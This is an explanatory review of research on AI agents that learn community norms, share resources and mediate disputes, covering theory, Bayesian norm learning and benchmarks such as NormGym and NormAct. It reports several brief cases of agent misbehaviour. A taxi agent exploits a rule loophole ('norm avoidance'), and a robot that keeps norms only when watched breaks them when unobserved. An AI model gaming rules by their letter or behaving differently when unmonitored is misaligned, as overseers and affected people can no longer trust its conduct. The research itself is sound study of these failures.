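# Norm-sensitive AI agents that share resources fairly and mediate conflicts: prospects and limits

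## What would an agent have to do to respect norms, share fairly and settle disputes?

A norm-sensitive AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own and adjusts them to the standards of the community it acts in. Most such systems today are LLM agents. These are built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, and they take many steps toward a goal, whereas a chatbot only replies. An agent may work for one person but affect dozens of others who never gave it an instruction. Human groups faced the resulting problems long before computers existed, so the research borrows heavily from law, economics and political science.

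*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of how well agents pick up unfamiliar rules, begins with the example of a care home. A new member of staff has to find out where to walk in the common room without disturbing residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. None of these rules are written down. The newcomer learns them by watching, making a few mistakes and noticing when someone frowns or speaks sharply, and fairly soon behaves like everyone else. A care robot would face the same problem.

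If we extend the example so that two residents want different channels and each insists that it is their turn, the robot has three jobs: to follow the rules of the room, divide scarce things (snacks, television time), and do something useful about the quarrel.

### Norms and their neighbours

A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, and group members keep it in force by how they react. Li and colleagues use this definition in their test, where an agent can always walk into a forbidden zone and only the public penalty that follows makes the zone forbidden. A sanction is any penalty that others impose for breaking a norm. Most sanctions are mild and carry little information. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) lists silence, avoidance, displays of disapproval, withdrawal of cooperation and exclusion. A resident who turns her chair away from the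 robot sanctions it without telling it why, which is one reason learning a norm is harder than following an instruction.

Norms also cover almost every act, as Wynn and colleagues point out. "You may read what you like" is as much a norm as a ban on certain books. Many norms are arbitrary, and people enforce them even though they have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The literature calls these norms "silly rules", and the usual examples are dress codes and greeting rituals.

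Preferences, values, conventions and laws are easy to confuse with norms. A preference is a ranking of options, such as a resident's wish to watch the news rather than the quiz. Values are what residents care about, such as quiet and their dignity. A convention is a practice people follow because everybody else does, such as keeping to the left in the corridor. The risk of bumping into someone is enough to keep people to the left, but the convention also becomes a norm once people start scolding those who walk on the right. Laws, such as the national rules on who may hand out medicines, are rules that an identifiable body declares to be law.

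A poll of the room could show the robot that most residents prefer the quiz, but not whether switching over in the middle of the news is an offence. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering records how someone ranks options but not why, and that it cannot represent a norm that people share.

A common-pool resource is one that many people can draw on and that overuse can exhaust, such as a fishery or, on a small scale, the home's snack cupboard. A mediator is a third party that helps disputants reach their own agreement but cannot impose one, such as a robot that asks the two residents whether they would swap evenings. An arbitrator makes a decision that binds the disputants. A robot that takes the remote and announces a winner is acting as an arbitrator, and it is not obvious who gave it the authority to do so.

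### Why people keep to rules nobody wrote

The most influential account of norms in this literature comes from the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they define a normative social order as an equilibrium, a stable pattern in which behaviour follows the community's evaluations, and ask what could sustain this pattern if there were no police and nobody was especially fond of rules.

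The model has three agents, two buyers and a seller. In each period the seller may get a chance to cut corners at a buyer's expense. Each buyer has a view of what counts as cheating that neither the other buyer nor the seller can see. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period, and cheating becomes unprofitable only if both buyers do this at once.

So the buyers have to punish the same acts at the same time, including acts that harmed only the other buyer (third-party punishment). They cannot coordinate this through private opinion, so they need a public classification of which acts to punish. A classification institution is anything that supplies one, from unspoken custom to a court.

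Coordination is only half the problem, because a boycott costs the boycotter a period of trade. It is worth the price only if the shared classification condemns, often enough, the acts that this particular buyer minds. The condition is simple to write down. Let V be the value of a good delivery, P the price, and θ the chance in any period that an undeterred seller cheats the buyer, leaving a worthless delivery. Let r be the share of that cheating, as the buyer sees it, that the public classification also condemns, and let δ be the weight the buyer puts on the next period relative to this one. A boycott gives up an ordinary period's profit, (1 − θ)V − P. It protects a gain of θrV in every later period, assuming that a buyer who sits out a boycott shows everyone that the scheme has stopped paying and so ends it. Boycotting is therefore worthwhile when

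δθrV / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − θ)V − P.

Suppose, for illustration, that V = 100, P = 60 and θ = 0.2. An ordinary period then yields 20, and deterrence adds 20r to each later one. If δ = 0.9, r need only be about 0.11, so a patient buyer will help enforce a classification that catches just one in nine of the acts they object to. If δ = 0.5, r must be 1, so the classification must catch all of them. People can therefore tolerate more disagreement about the rules when they expect to go on living together for longer.

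In the last step of Hadfield and Weingast's account, the seller complies, expecting a joint boycott for any conduct the shared classification condemns. They accept that people also care about fairness, and the experiments they review suggest that many will punish unfair conduct even at a loss to themselves. The model shows that an order could survive without this concern for fairness, which makes it attractive to people who build artificial agents. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that it does not explain how an order gets started.

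The shared classification must serve everyone whose help with punishment is essential, which Hadfield and Weingast call universality, but they add that it need not serve anyone else. A norm can therefore be stable even if it completely neglects a resident who is too frail to scold anybody, because her help is not essential.

There must be one classification for disapproval to enforce a norm. If half the room scolds anyone who changes the channel during a programme and the other half scolds anyone who refuses to change it, every choice draws some disapproval, but none draws enough to deter people, and a newcomer can't learn what is expected. A group can tolerate less ambiguity than one might guess, because each person must be able to predict the verdict and be confident that the others predict the same one.

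A small group can settle questions about its norms by talking. As membership grows and new kinds of case arise, gaps and conflicts in the norms multiply, and it helps to have someone to make the final decision. Medieval Iceland, which had no state enforcement, had a Law Speaker, and a care home might have a manager or a residents' committee. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such a body can coordinate punishment only if its classifications are public, clear, stable and general enough for people to predict new cases, and if it reasons neutrally and hears evidence and argument. This arrangement may fail if members' views are too far apart, if the body is erratic or open to bribes, or if people are unsure whether others still follow the old rules.

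### Knowing a norm and keeping it

To respect a community's norms, a robot needs both normative competence and normative compliance. Normative competence is the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions which norms the community enforces, and to adjust to them. Normative compliance is acting on a known norm even when breaking it would benefit the robot.

Suppose the robot has learned that residents object when it crosses between the armchairs and the television, so in the afternoon it goes around. Late in the evening, only one resident is left, half asleep and unlikely to complain. A robot that is merely competent would then take the direct route because it is quicker.

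The scoring in NormGym illustrates the gap between understanding norms and complying with them. The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a fixed penalty, λ, for each sanction. An agent that maximises this sum will break a norm it understands whenever the gain exceeds λ times the chance of a sanction. In NormGym that chance is always one, because every violation draws an immediate public mark, so the test cannot show what an agent would do unobserved. In a care home the chance is usually much lower. Competence can be measured by comparing what the agent achieves with what it would have achieved had it known the norms from the start, but measuring compliance requires counting violations, including those that nobody punished.

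An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by being willing to follow the rules but not knowing them. This may be the more common failure for current models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of episodes when they told it the norm, and in 44.0% when it had to work out the norm itself.

### Could someone write the rules down in advance?

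Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can state all the rules an AI system would need. They draw on the economics of contracts. A complete contract would fix what a worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and real contracts never come close. The parties cannot foresee every state, covering the ones they do foresee may not be worth the effort, and no court could verify some of the facts. Sometimes the parties do better to leave a gap on purpose and fill it once they know more. An AI designer faces close parallels to all these obstacles when writing a reward function, the formula that scores the system's actions.

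In their example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human mover hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but the surrounding norms fill that gap, since she and her employer both know that courts, customers and colleagues would hold her responsible for breaking it.

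Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that adding a clause about vases, or a general instruction to disturb as little as possible, would not solve the problem, because the right action varies with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients themselves may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that loading a community's particular norms into the machine is as hopeless as writing the complete contract. They conjecture that the machine instead needs some way to consult those norms when a case arises. Norms and laws have gaps too, so consulting them often means predicting how the group would classify something it has never seen.

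The argument shows that there will always be a gap, but not that the gap is large. The best reply is that broad training plus a few stated rules may cover nearly everything. The AI company Anthropic has taken roughly this approach with its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* says that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate but often fail to anticipate every situation, whereas cultivating good judgment allows a model to adapt to new cases. A spokesperson gave the same reason in Fortune (2026), saying that models need to generalise from broad principles.

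There is evidence for the reply. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the average appropriateness ratings that 555 Americans had given to 555 everyday situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any participant, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since the participants were giving their own ratings and not guessing the average. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that people's ratings largely report what they take the shared standard to be. Even so, a robot that starts with this much knowledge of American manners has much less to learn.

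This advantage shrinks when models estimate norms across different societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 situations in 90 societies. The models put the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Their estimates of which societies were stricter about a given act correlated only weakly with the survey, at 0.23 to 0.33 on average. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

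No survey covers the norms of a single care home. The manager could give the robot a list of house rules, which would help with the rules that staff can put into words. But stated rules can also misfire, and Edelman and colleagues mention AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. A wise and kind agent could work out that it shouldn't wake a sleeping resident, but it could not infer from any principle that the chair by the window belongs, by long custom, to one particular person. It would have to learn such arbitrary norms by observation or by being told. The reply therefore looks strong for ordinary conduct in well-documented societies and weak wherever local custom decides the matter. How often that happens is an empirical question.

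### Three jobs that do not come apart

The care home example suggests that separately building a rule-follower, a divider and a peacemaker would not work. There are precise criteria for judging how a robot divides ten biscuits among ten residents. But if the residents hold that whoever queues first chooses first, or that those who missed lunch get two, a robot that fairly hands out one each breaks their rule. One of the four families of norms in NormGym consists of such rules, which set how many people may use a place, which group may take which seats, and in what order people may claim them. A division that the group does not accept needs constant defending, and with a common-pool resource even an accepted division fails if nobody reacts when someone takes too much.

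The quarrel over the television is similar. The two residents may agree on every fact, including that one had the remote first and that the other always watches the quiz on Thursdays, but disagree about which rule applies. A mediator that treats this as a clash of preferences and seeks a halfway compromise will miss why each of them is angry. It may also strike a bargain that the other residents refuse to honour because they still enforce whatever rule they thought applied.

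The robot also influences the residents' norms. If it settles the same quarrel the same way for a month, residents will begin to expect that outcome and scold anyone who departs from it. The robot will then be, in a small way, the room's classification institution, even though nobody decided that it should be.

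## How can an agent learn a community's norms?

A care robot could learn in two ways that it should not pass between the armchairs and the television. Someone could write the rule in a form the robot's software can apply, or the robot could infer it from what residents do and what they punish. Written rules are easier to inspect and correct than inferred ones, but they cover only what someone thought to write.

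### Writing norms down

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs act in a shared environment, wrote norms as formal rules long before large language models existed. Many borrow from deontic logic, which deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A permission often serves as an exception to an obligation or a prohibition. Other rules specify when one thing counts as another. For example, in Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person is the manager.

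Designers then have to decide how strictly the rules constrain the agent. Some designs that Alcaraz surveys delete forbidden actions from the agent's options, while others only label them as forbidden, so that the agent can still break a norm when two norms conflict. Designers can also subtract a penalty for each violation, which fits naturally with reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

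The thesis uses an autonomous taxi to show how a penalty can fail. A customer is waiting beside a city road near a car park. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 but breaks a parking rule. Driving to the car park at 70 km/h has an expected reward of 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h or 30 km/h breaks no rule and has an expected reward of 60 or 40, respectively. If each violation reduces the reward by λ, the taxi will stop on the road whenever λ is below 40. The designer can raise λ, but if rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is always large enough.

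Alcaraz's agent therefore keeps two estimates for every action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It picks the action with the highest expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations, so it drives to the car park at 50 km/h. If every action breaks some norm, it takes one that breaks the fewest.

During training, a set of "avatars" determines whether a violation has occurred. Each avatar holds the arguments of one interested party. For example, the ban on stopping in the road applies by default. The taxi company's avatar contributes an argument for an exception, because taxis have to let customers in. The law enforcement avatar counters with the argument that the exception does not apply when there is a parking space nearby. No other argument defeats this one, so the exception fails and the ban applies. Anyone can read the arguments afterwards and see why the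 agent received a violation signal.

In a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, the trained taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points available to a fully compliant driver. In a variant where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, it earned the maximum without any violations by exploiting a loophole. The speed limit did not apply to taxis carrying a passenger in the evening, so the taxi waited until evening to collect the customer. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and it is a danger wherever designers score an agent against the letter of a rule.

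The larger difficulty is getting the rules in the first place. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of expert systems in the 1980s could trace every conclusion back to a rule, but the systems failed on any question outside the rules, and collecting rules from experts by hand was slow. Large language models start with far more general knowledge, but a rule placed in the prompt lasts only for that session, and making it permanent through retraining is expensive. Alcaraz offers a way to learn the exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour, but somebody must supply the norm itself, and an operator cannot add a new norm to an agent that has finished training. Somebody would still have to find out what the norms of a particular care home are.

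### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that start with no rules. The agents live in simulated worlds where they can "zap" each other. A first zap freezes its target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark lasts takes ten points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. Whenever one agent has another within range, every agent in the group learns what the first one saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.

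Each agent has a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and predicts the probability that the group would punish the agent in it. The classifier learns by comparing its predictions with the public record. A separate network chooses the agent's actions, and it receives an extra reward that depends on the classifier:

- a bonus of α for zapping an agent when the predicted probability of punishment is at least 0.5;
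- a loss of β for zapping an agent when the predicted probability is below 0.5;
- nothing for holding fire.

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The agents thus earn a reward for punishing as the group punishes, but none for obeying. They obey only because being zapped lowers their reward. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a route to normative competence, and it gives an agent no reason to comply when nobody can zap it.

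In one test game, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more it dominates the field, so everyone gains if all the agents plant the same one. But half prefer red berries, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier converged more strongly on one colour and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the gain came from a change in how the agents used zaps.

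Vinitsky and colleagues describe the mechanism as a bandwagon. Early zapping is close to random, but if it happens to lean against grey agents, every classifier picks up the pattern and the bonus then strengthens it. A bad start is amplified in the same way. In some runs the group settled on blue berries, which were nobody's favourite. (Whether a norm like that deserves to be followed is a separate question from whether an agent has learned it.)

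The researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps because, when training continued, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish why. One plausible cause is that once the norm works and nobody shirks, nobody is punished for shirking, so the classifier gets no new examples and stops classifying shirking as an offence. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but a frozen classifier cannot track a norm that later changes.

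The experiment has other limits that matter for a care home. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents with the full public record. The classifier also looks at a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible trace, and jumping the snack queue leaves none. Finally, the agents were forming their norms together, so the experiment is better evidence that sanctions can create a shared standard than that a newcomer can quickly learn an existing one.

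### Inferring rules from what people forgo

An agent can also learn from people who follow the norms. If residents keep taking the long way round to the snack table, there may be a rule against the short way. Li and colleagues write that compliant behaviour narrows the set of possible norms, while sanctions are direct evidence of what the community treats as impermissible.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) turn this idea into a method in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches. It does this in a Markov game, where several agents act at once in each situation, their joint actions help determine the next one, and each agent receives its own reward.

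The learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms, that everyone else already knows them, and that people otherwise pursue their own interests. The second assumption is often false, but it spares the learner from working out what each person believes about the rules. For each candidate rule, the learner plans ahead to estimate how good each action would be for someone bound by that rule, and it treats better actions as more likely. An action is evidence for a rule if it makes little sense for a self-interested agent but would make sense if the rule were in force.

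The revision follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in odds (a probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9):

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the rule holds ÷ chance of the observation if it does not).

Suppose the care robot must work out whether the strip of floor in front of the television is off limits. It starts with a 10% probability that entering is forbidden. Residents who would gain by taking this short cut do so 5% of the time if it is forbidden and 60% of the time if it is not. If somebody enters, another resident visibly scolds them 80% of the time if entering is forbidden and 2% of the time if it is not. The robot sees three residents go round, then a fourth walk straight through and get scolded.

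| What the robot sees | Odds multiplied by | Probability that entry is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.10 |
| First resident goes round | 0.95 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 2.4 | 0.21 |
| Second resident goes round | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Third resident goes round | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| Fourth resident enters | 0.05 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Someone scolds the fourth resident | 0.80 ÷ 0.02 = 40 | 0.83 |

The entry cancels nearly all of what the robot had learned from the three abstentions, because people seldom enter forbidden places. The scolding more than restores it. Together, the entry and the scolding multiply the odds by about 3.3, and two more abstentions would have raised them further.

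The robot must still decide whether a probability of 0.83 is high enough to obey the rule. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formal model, the agent subtracts from its reward a penalty for breaking a rule, multiplied by the probability that the rule is in force. If going round lowers the robot's reward by 1 and the penalty for breaking the rule is 5, it should go round as soon as the probability passes 0.2, which happens after a single abstention. In their main learning experiment, they used a simpler cutoff, and the newcomer obeyed any rule to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.95. In the example, six abstentions in a row would be enough to reach this cutoff.

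### From one rule to sixty-eight

The simulated world in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments had apple orchards, private territories and a river that the agents had to keep clean for the apples to grow back. The learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. Some were prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. Others were obligations that depended on an agent's role, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. The learner started with 68 candidate rules and assigned each a probability of 0.05. The agents were designed to count breaking a rule they believed in as a loss, so they had a reason to comply even though no one punished violations.

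The Bayesian learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits directly from reward had needed millions. The comparison somewhat overstates the Bayesian learner's advantage, because it was given a list of rules that included the true ones and a reasonably accurate model of the world and the other agents' goals.

By the end of an episode, the learner had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real (roughly four real rules and nine false ones). More watching had lowered this share, which was 47% a quarter of the way through the episode. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6% of the accepted rules were real.

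Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones. A river that is more than 40% polluted is also more than 30% polluted, so the same behaviour supports a duty to clean at either level. A full Bayesian calculation would lower the probability of a rule when another explained the behaviour better, but it would have to consider every possible set of the 68 candidate rules. There are 2^68 such sets, so the researchers updated the probability of each rule as if it were the only one.

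The learner also missed a real duty. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner around the map to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this rule was only 0.4, because it could not distinguish people who were trying to comply and failing from people who had no such duty.

### How the evidence misleads

An agent can easily mistake a habit for a norm. The robot's calculation assumes that 60% of residents would take the short cut if they were free to. Suppose that only 10% would, because most of them sit on the other side of the room. Three abstentions should then raise the probability of a rule from 0.10 to just 0.12. A robot that still assumes 60% will reach 0.60, and after ten abstentions it will be 99.8% sure of a rule that may not exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found errors of this kind and called them "accidentally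 fulfilled prohibitions". Their learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, when the cleaners simply never let it get that dirty. Similarly, Alcaraz points out that if someone takes a lift to the tenth floor when they could have taken the stairs, it does not follow that they had to take the lift.

Repetition by one person adds to the problem. If all three abstentions came from the same resident, who has a bad knee, they should count for little more than one. Wynn and colleagues found a related weakness in language-model agents, which copy the quirks of individual group members along with the norm the group enforces. The researchers suggest asking whether the group would still have punished the act if the quirk had been absent, though an agent can seldom tell this from observation alone.

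When violations are rare, an agent hardly ever sees the most telling evidence of a norm, which is someone being scolded for breaking it. If the strip is forbidden, a resident who would gain from crossing it enters and gets scolded only 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8). Duties that fall on few people are even harder to observe. In another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, novices gradually replaced older agents. A ban that applied to everyone survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tied to particular roles died out even when agents lived for 600, partly because newcomers had few chances to see anyone carry them out.

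The robot could test the norm by entering the strip itself. This is much more informative than watching somebody else do it, because the robot's own decision to enter is not evidence of whether entry is forbidden, so only the reaction counts. A scolding would raise the probability that entry is forbidden from 0.60 to 0.98, and silence would lower it to 0.23. But the test risks offending people, and some norms are too important to test in this way.

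Silence is good evidence only if the robot would have noticed a sanction. Suppose the fourth resident walks through and the others complain about it later, in the corridor. The robot sees an entry with no punishment, and its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.02. If it knew that it witnesses only a quarter of all scoldings, its probability would fall only to 0.09, which is still low but easier to reverse. *SCENE* (2026), a test of norm learning in group chats, describes friends who respond to bad news with jokes. If a newcomer offers earnest sympathy instead, the friends may ignore the newcomer or gossip where the newcomer may never hear it. Vinitsky and colleagues' rule that not punishing an act counts as approving it would work poorly in such a group.

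Agents may also sanction each other for reasons other than enforcing a norm. In the berry game, they sometimes zapped each other to get at the berries. If residents snap at people for unrelated reasons 10% of the time instead of 2%, the scolding multiplies the odds by 8 instead of 40. Seeing the fourth resident enter and get scolded would then lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.50.

Norms also change, sometimes within a single episode of repeated interaction, as Wynn and colleagues note. Suppose the robot has watched ten residents cross the strip without complaint, and the residents then agree to ban crossing. If the robot treats norms as fixed, it will need to see residents avoid crossing 50 times in a row before it considers the ban more likely than not. The usual fix is to allow for change. If the robot assumes a 1% chance before each observation that the rule has switched, five times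 is enough, although it can then never be completely sure of any norm. This doesn't help when residents quietly stop caring about an old ban, because if everyone still goes round out of caution, nobody finds out that they no longer need to.

The hardest failure to detect occurs when the robot's list of candidate rules omits the true one. Suppose residents object to crossing only while a programme is on, but the robot considers only two rules, that crossing is always forbidden or never forbidden. In this example, one unpunished crossing outweighs nearly five abstentions as evidence. A robot that watches mostly during programmes will become almost certain that crossing is always forbidden, and one that watches mostly while the television is off will become almost certain that it never is. More observation makes each robot more confident in its wrong conclusion. Long runs of abstention alternating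 with long runs of free crossing are a warning sign, because they are very improbable under both candidates, but a robot that only compares the candidates with each other will miss it.

Tracking more circumstances helps only up to a point. If the robot tracks 20 yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the television is on or a nurse is present, and allows a ban to depend on up to three of them, there are nearly 10,000 possible bans on crossing the strip. Many will fit a week of observations by chance. Before it starts watching, the robot therefore needs some idea of how likely people are to have each rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could supply these starting probabilities. This should work best for norms that resemble the ones people have written about, and worst for arbitrary norms.

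## How well do current AI models pick up unfamiliar norms?

Large language models learn many norms from text, so testing whether they can learn a new one requires a norm that nobody has written about. Most tests use norms that people have written about. Yuan, Tang and colleagues based the 12,383 questions in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* on the school curriculum. *NormViz* (2026) uses images to cover greetings, dining and gift-giving in different countries. *EgoNormia* (2025) uses first-person video, and found that models understood physical social norms less well than people did. These tests measure how much a model can recall, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar rule.

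Models can also fail to apply norms that they can recall. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary errands in 550 simulated scenes, such as getting to the other side of a road that had a crosswalk. When the instructions mentioned no norms, the models reached their goals in 67.4% of trials but followed the relevant norm in only 24.7%. They complied more often when the prompt named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and more often still when it stated the rule. For Gemini 3 Pro, a description of the relevant objects in the scene helped more than a list of general norms from a large database. The models seem to have learned most of these norms but failed to connect them to the scene.

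### Fifty invented norms

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether a model can acquire a norm. Its world is a grid with ten layouts, including a café, a library and a post office, where six to ten agents go about their business. Their orange, green or blue shirts mark three social groups. The 50 norms are arbitrary and fall into four families:

- Access norms (12) limit where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
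- Procedure norms (11) govern how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at a counter, which may have to zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) govern shared resources, for example by allowing at most two agents in a zone.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it receives a picture of the room and a list of positions. It then moves or waits, and writes down its best guess at the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to see, and a red cross marks each offender for one step.

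The newcomer then uses its final guess in new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout. In each, it has to reach a target and then leave. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both goals without a violation, because an agent could otherwise score well by standing still. The researchers trained reinforcement learning agents from scratch for a million steps on each norm. In the café tests, these agents did nothing but wait about a fifth of the time and succeeded at most 12.7% of the time.

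The table gives the percentage of successful episodes in the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Best human result per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

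Li and colleagues tested four small open models, and none scored above 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 dropped only to 51.3% in unfamiliar layouts and GPT-5.6 Sol to 40.7%, so most of what they had learned carried over from the café.

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm (last row of the table) removed about five-sixths of its failures, so most of them came from not having the right rule. The rest came from trouble applying the rule or finishing the task. Li and colleagues ran this comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so trouble with navigation can't explain most of its failures either.

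Allocation norms matter most for an agent that has to share resources, and the models rank differently on them. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5, but only by 16 successes to 10 in 33 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 15.2% of the time when it knew the norm, and people's best results were lower than in any other family of norms. This is probably because allocation norms depend on who is already in a zone, which group they belong to, or which seat someone filled last. A newcomer has to track such facts both to discover the norm and to obey it.

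Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, or about four people per norm, and Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm. The resulting human score of 88.0% shows that people can solve these tasks, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and being penalised. Li and colleagues found that the guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

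From step 40 to step 96 of one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. During that time, the other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. NormGym penalises every violation, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the guess. The model changed its guess only when it received a penalty itself.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable, because seeing others comply is usually weak evidence for any particular norm. That doesn't justify overlooking 173 counterexamples, but the way NormGym presents the evidence may explain part of the problem. When the newcomer breaks the norm, its prompt includes a written notice, and its memory keeps up to five older violations after they drop out of a ten-step window. When another agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears in the picture for one step. The memory lists where the other agents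 stood but not whether they were penalized. To use the 173 moves, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to work out who had moved near whom from lists of coordinates and check the pictures for crosses. Logging every agent's penalties in the same words would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

Most of the human participants, who used the same interface, said they relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations. Watching others therefore provided usable evidence, at least for someone who could remember more than ten steps back. A care robot that could not learn this way would have to offend residents to learn their norms.

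Li and colleagues also tried to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to pick up unfamiliar norms. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best method trained it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. This raised its success rate on the unseen norms from 0% to 13.7%, or seven episodes out of 51. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose much more, from 53.4% to 83.6%, but its guesses about the norm still hardly changed after it watched others. Better navigation may have contributed to the seven successes, since the model's rate of completing goals also nearly doubled. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

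### Adding a component that looks for norms

Another approach is to give the agent a separate component for working out norms, called a normative module. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built one for an agent that ran on GPT-4. The agent joins a farming community where one or more "chieftains" announce which fruit everyone should pick. It has to find out which chieftain, if any, the others obey. That chieftain is the community's classification institution.

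The module uses GPT-4 to predict whether the community and each chieftain would criticise a possible action. It gives each chieftain a weight, which falls when that chieftain's verdict differs from the community's. For instance, if each mismatch halved the weight, three mismatches would reduce it to one-eighth of its starting value. The agent then uses the weighted verdicts to avoid actions that are likely to draw criticism.

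When several chieftains competed, the agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while an agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit. In another experiment, the community ignored its only chieftain. With five neighbours to criticise it, the agent with the module almost entirely stopped obeying the chieftain, but the agent without it often continued. But Sarkar and colleagues made the learning fairly easy, because a critical neighbour could say which fruit the community was supposed to harvest.

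Wynn and colleagues removed that help in an experiment where a newcomer joins two other agents to debate 50 difficult exam questions. The two follow a hidden rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words, or writing "velmish" instead of "a". If the newcomer's message breaks the rule, they answer "No response." and withhold their reasoning. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, gets more questions right when it can read their reasoning, so it benefits from learning the rule. It mostly watches at first, then mostly takes part.

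As a baseline, Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates and no module. It rarely followed the rule, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. They then tried four modules, each of which rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it:

- Direct Edit gives a language model transcripts of the community's debates and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. It never states a rule.
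- Infer + Edit first summarises the rule in a sentence or two and then edits the draft to fit.
- Contrastive compares the community's own messages with newcomer messages that met a refusal. It looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference, and revises this rule after later debates.
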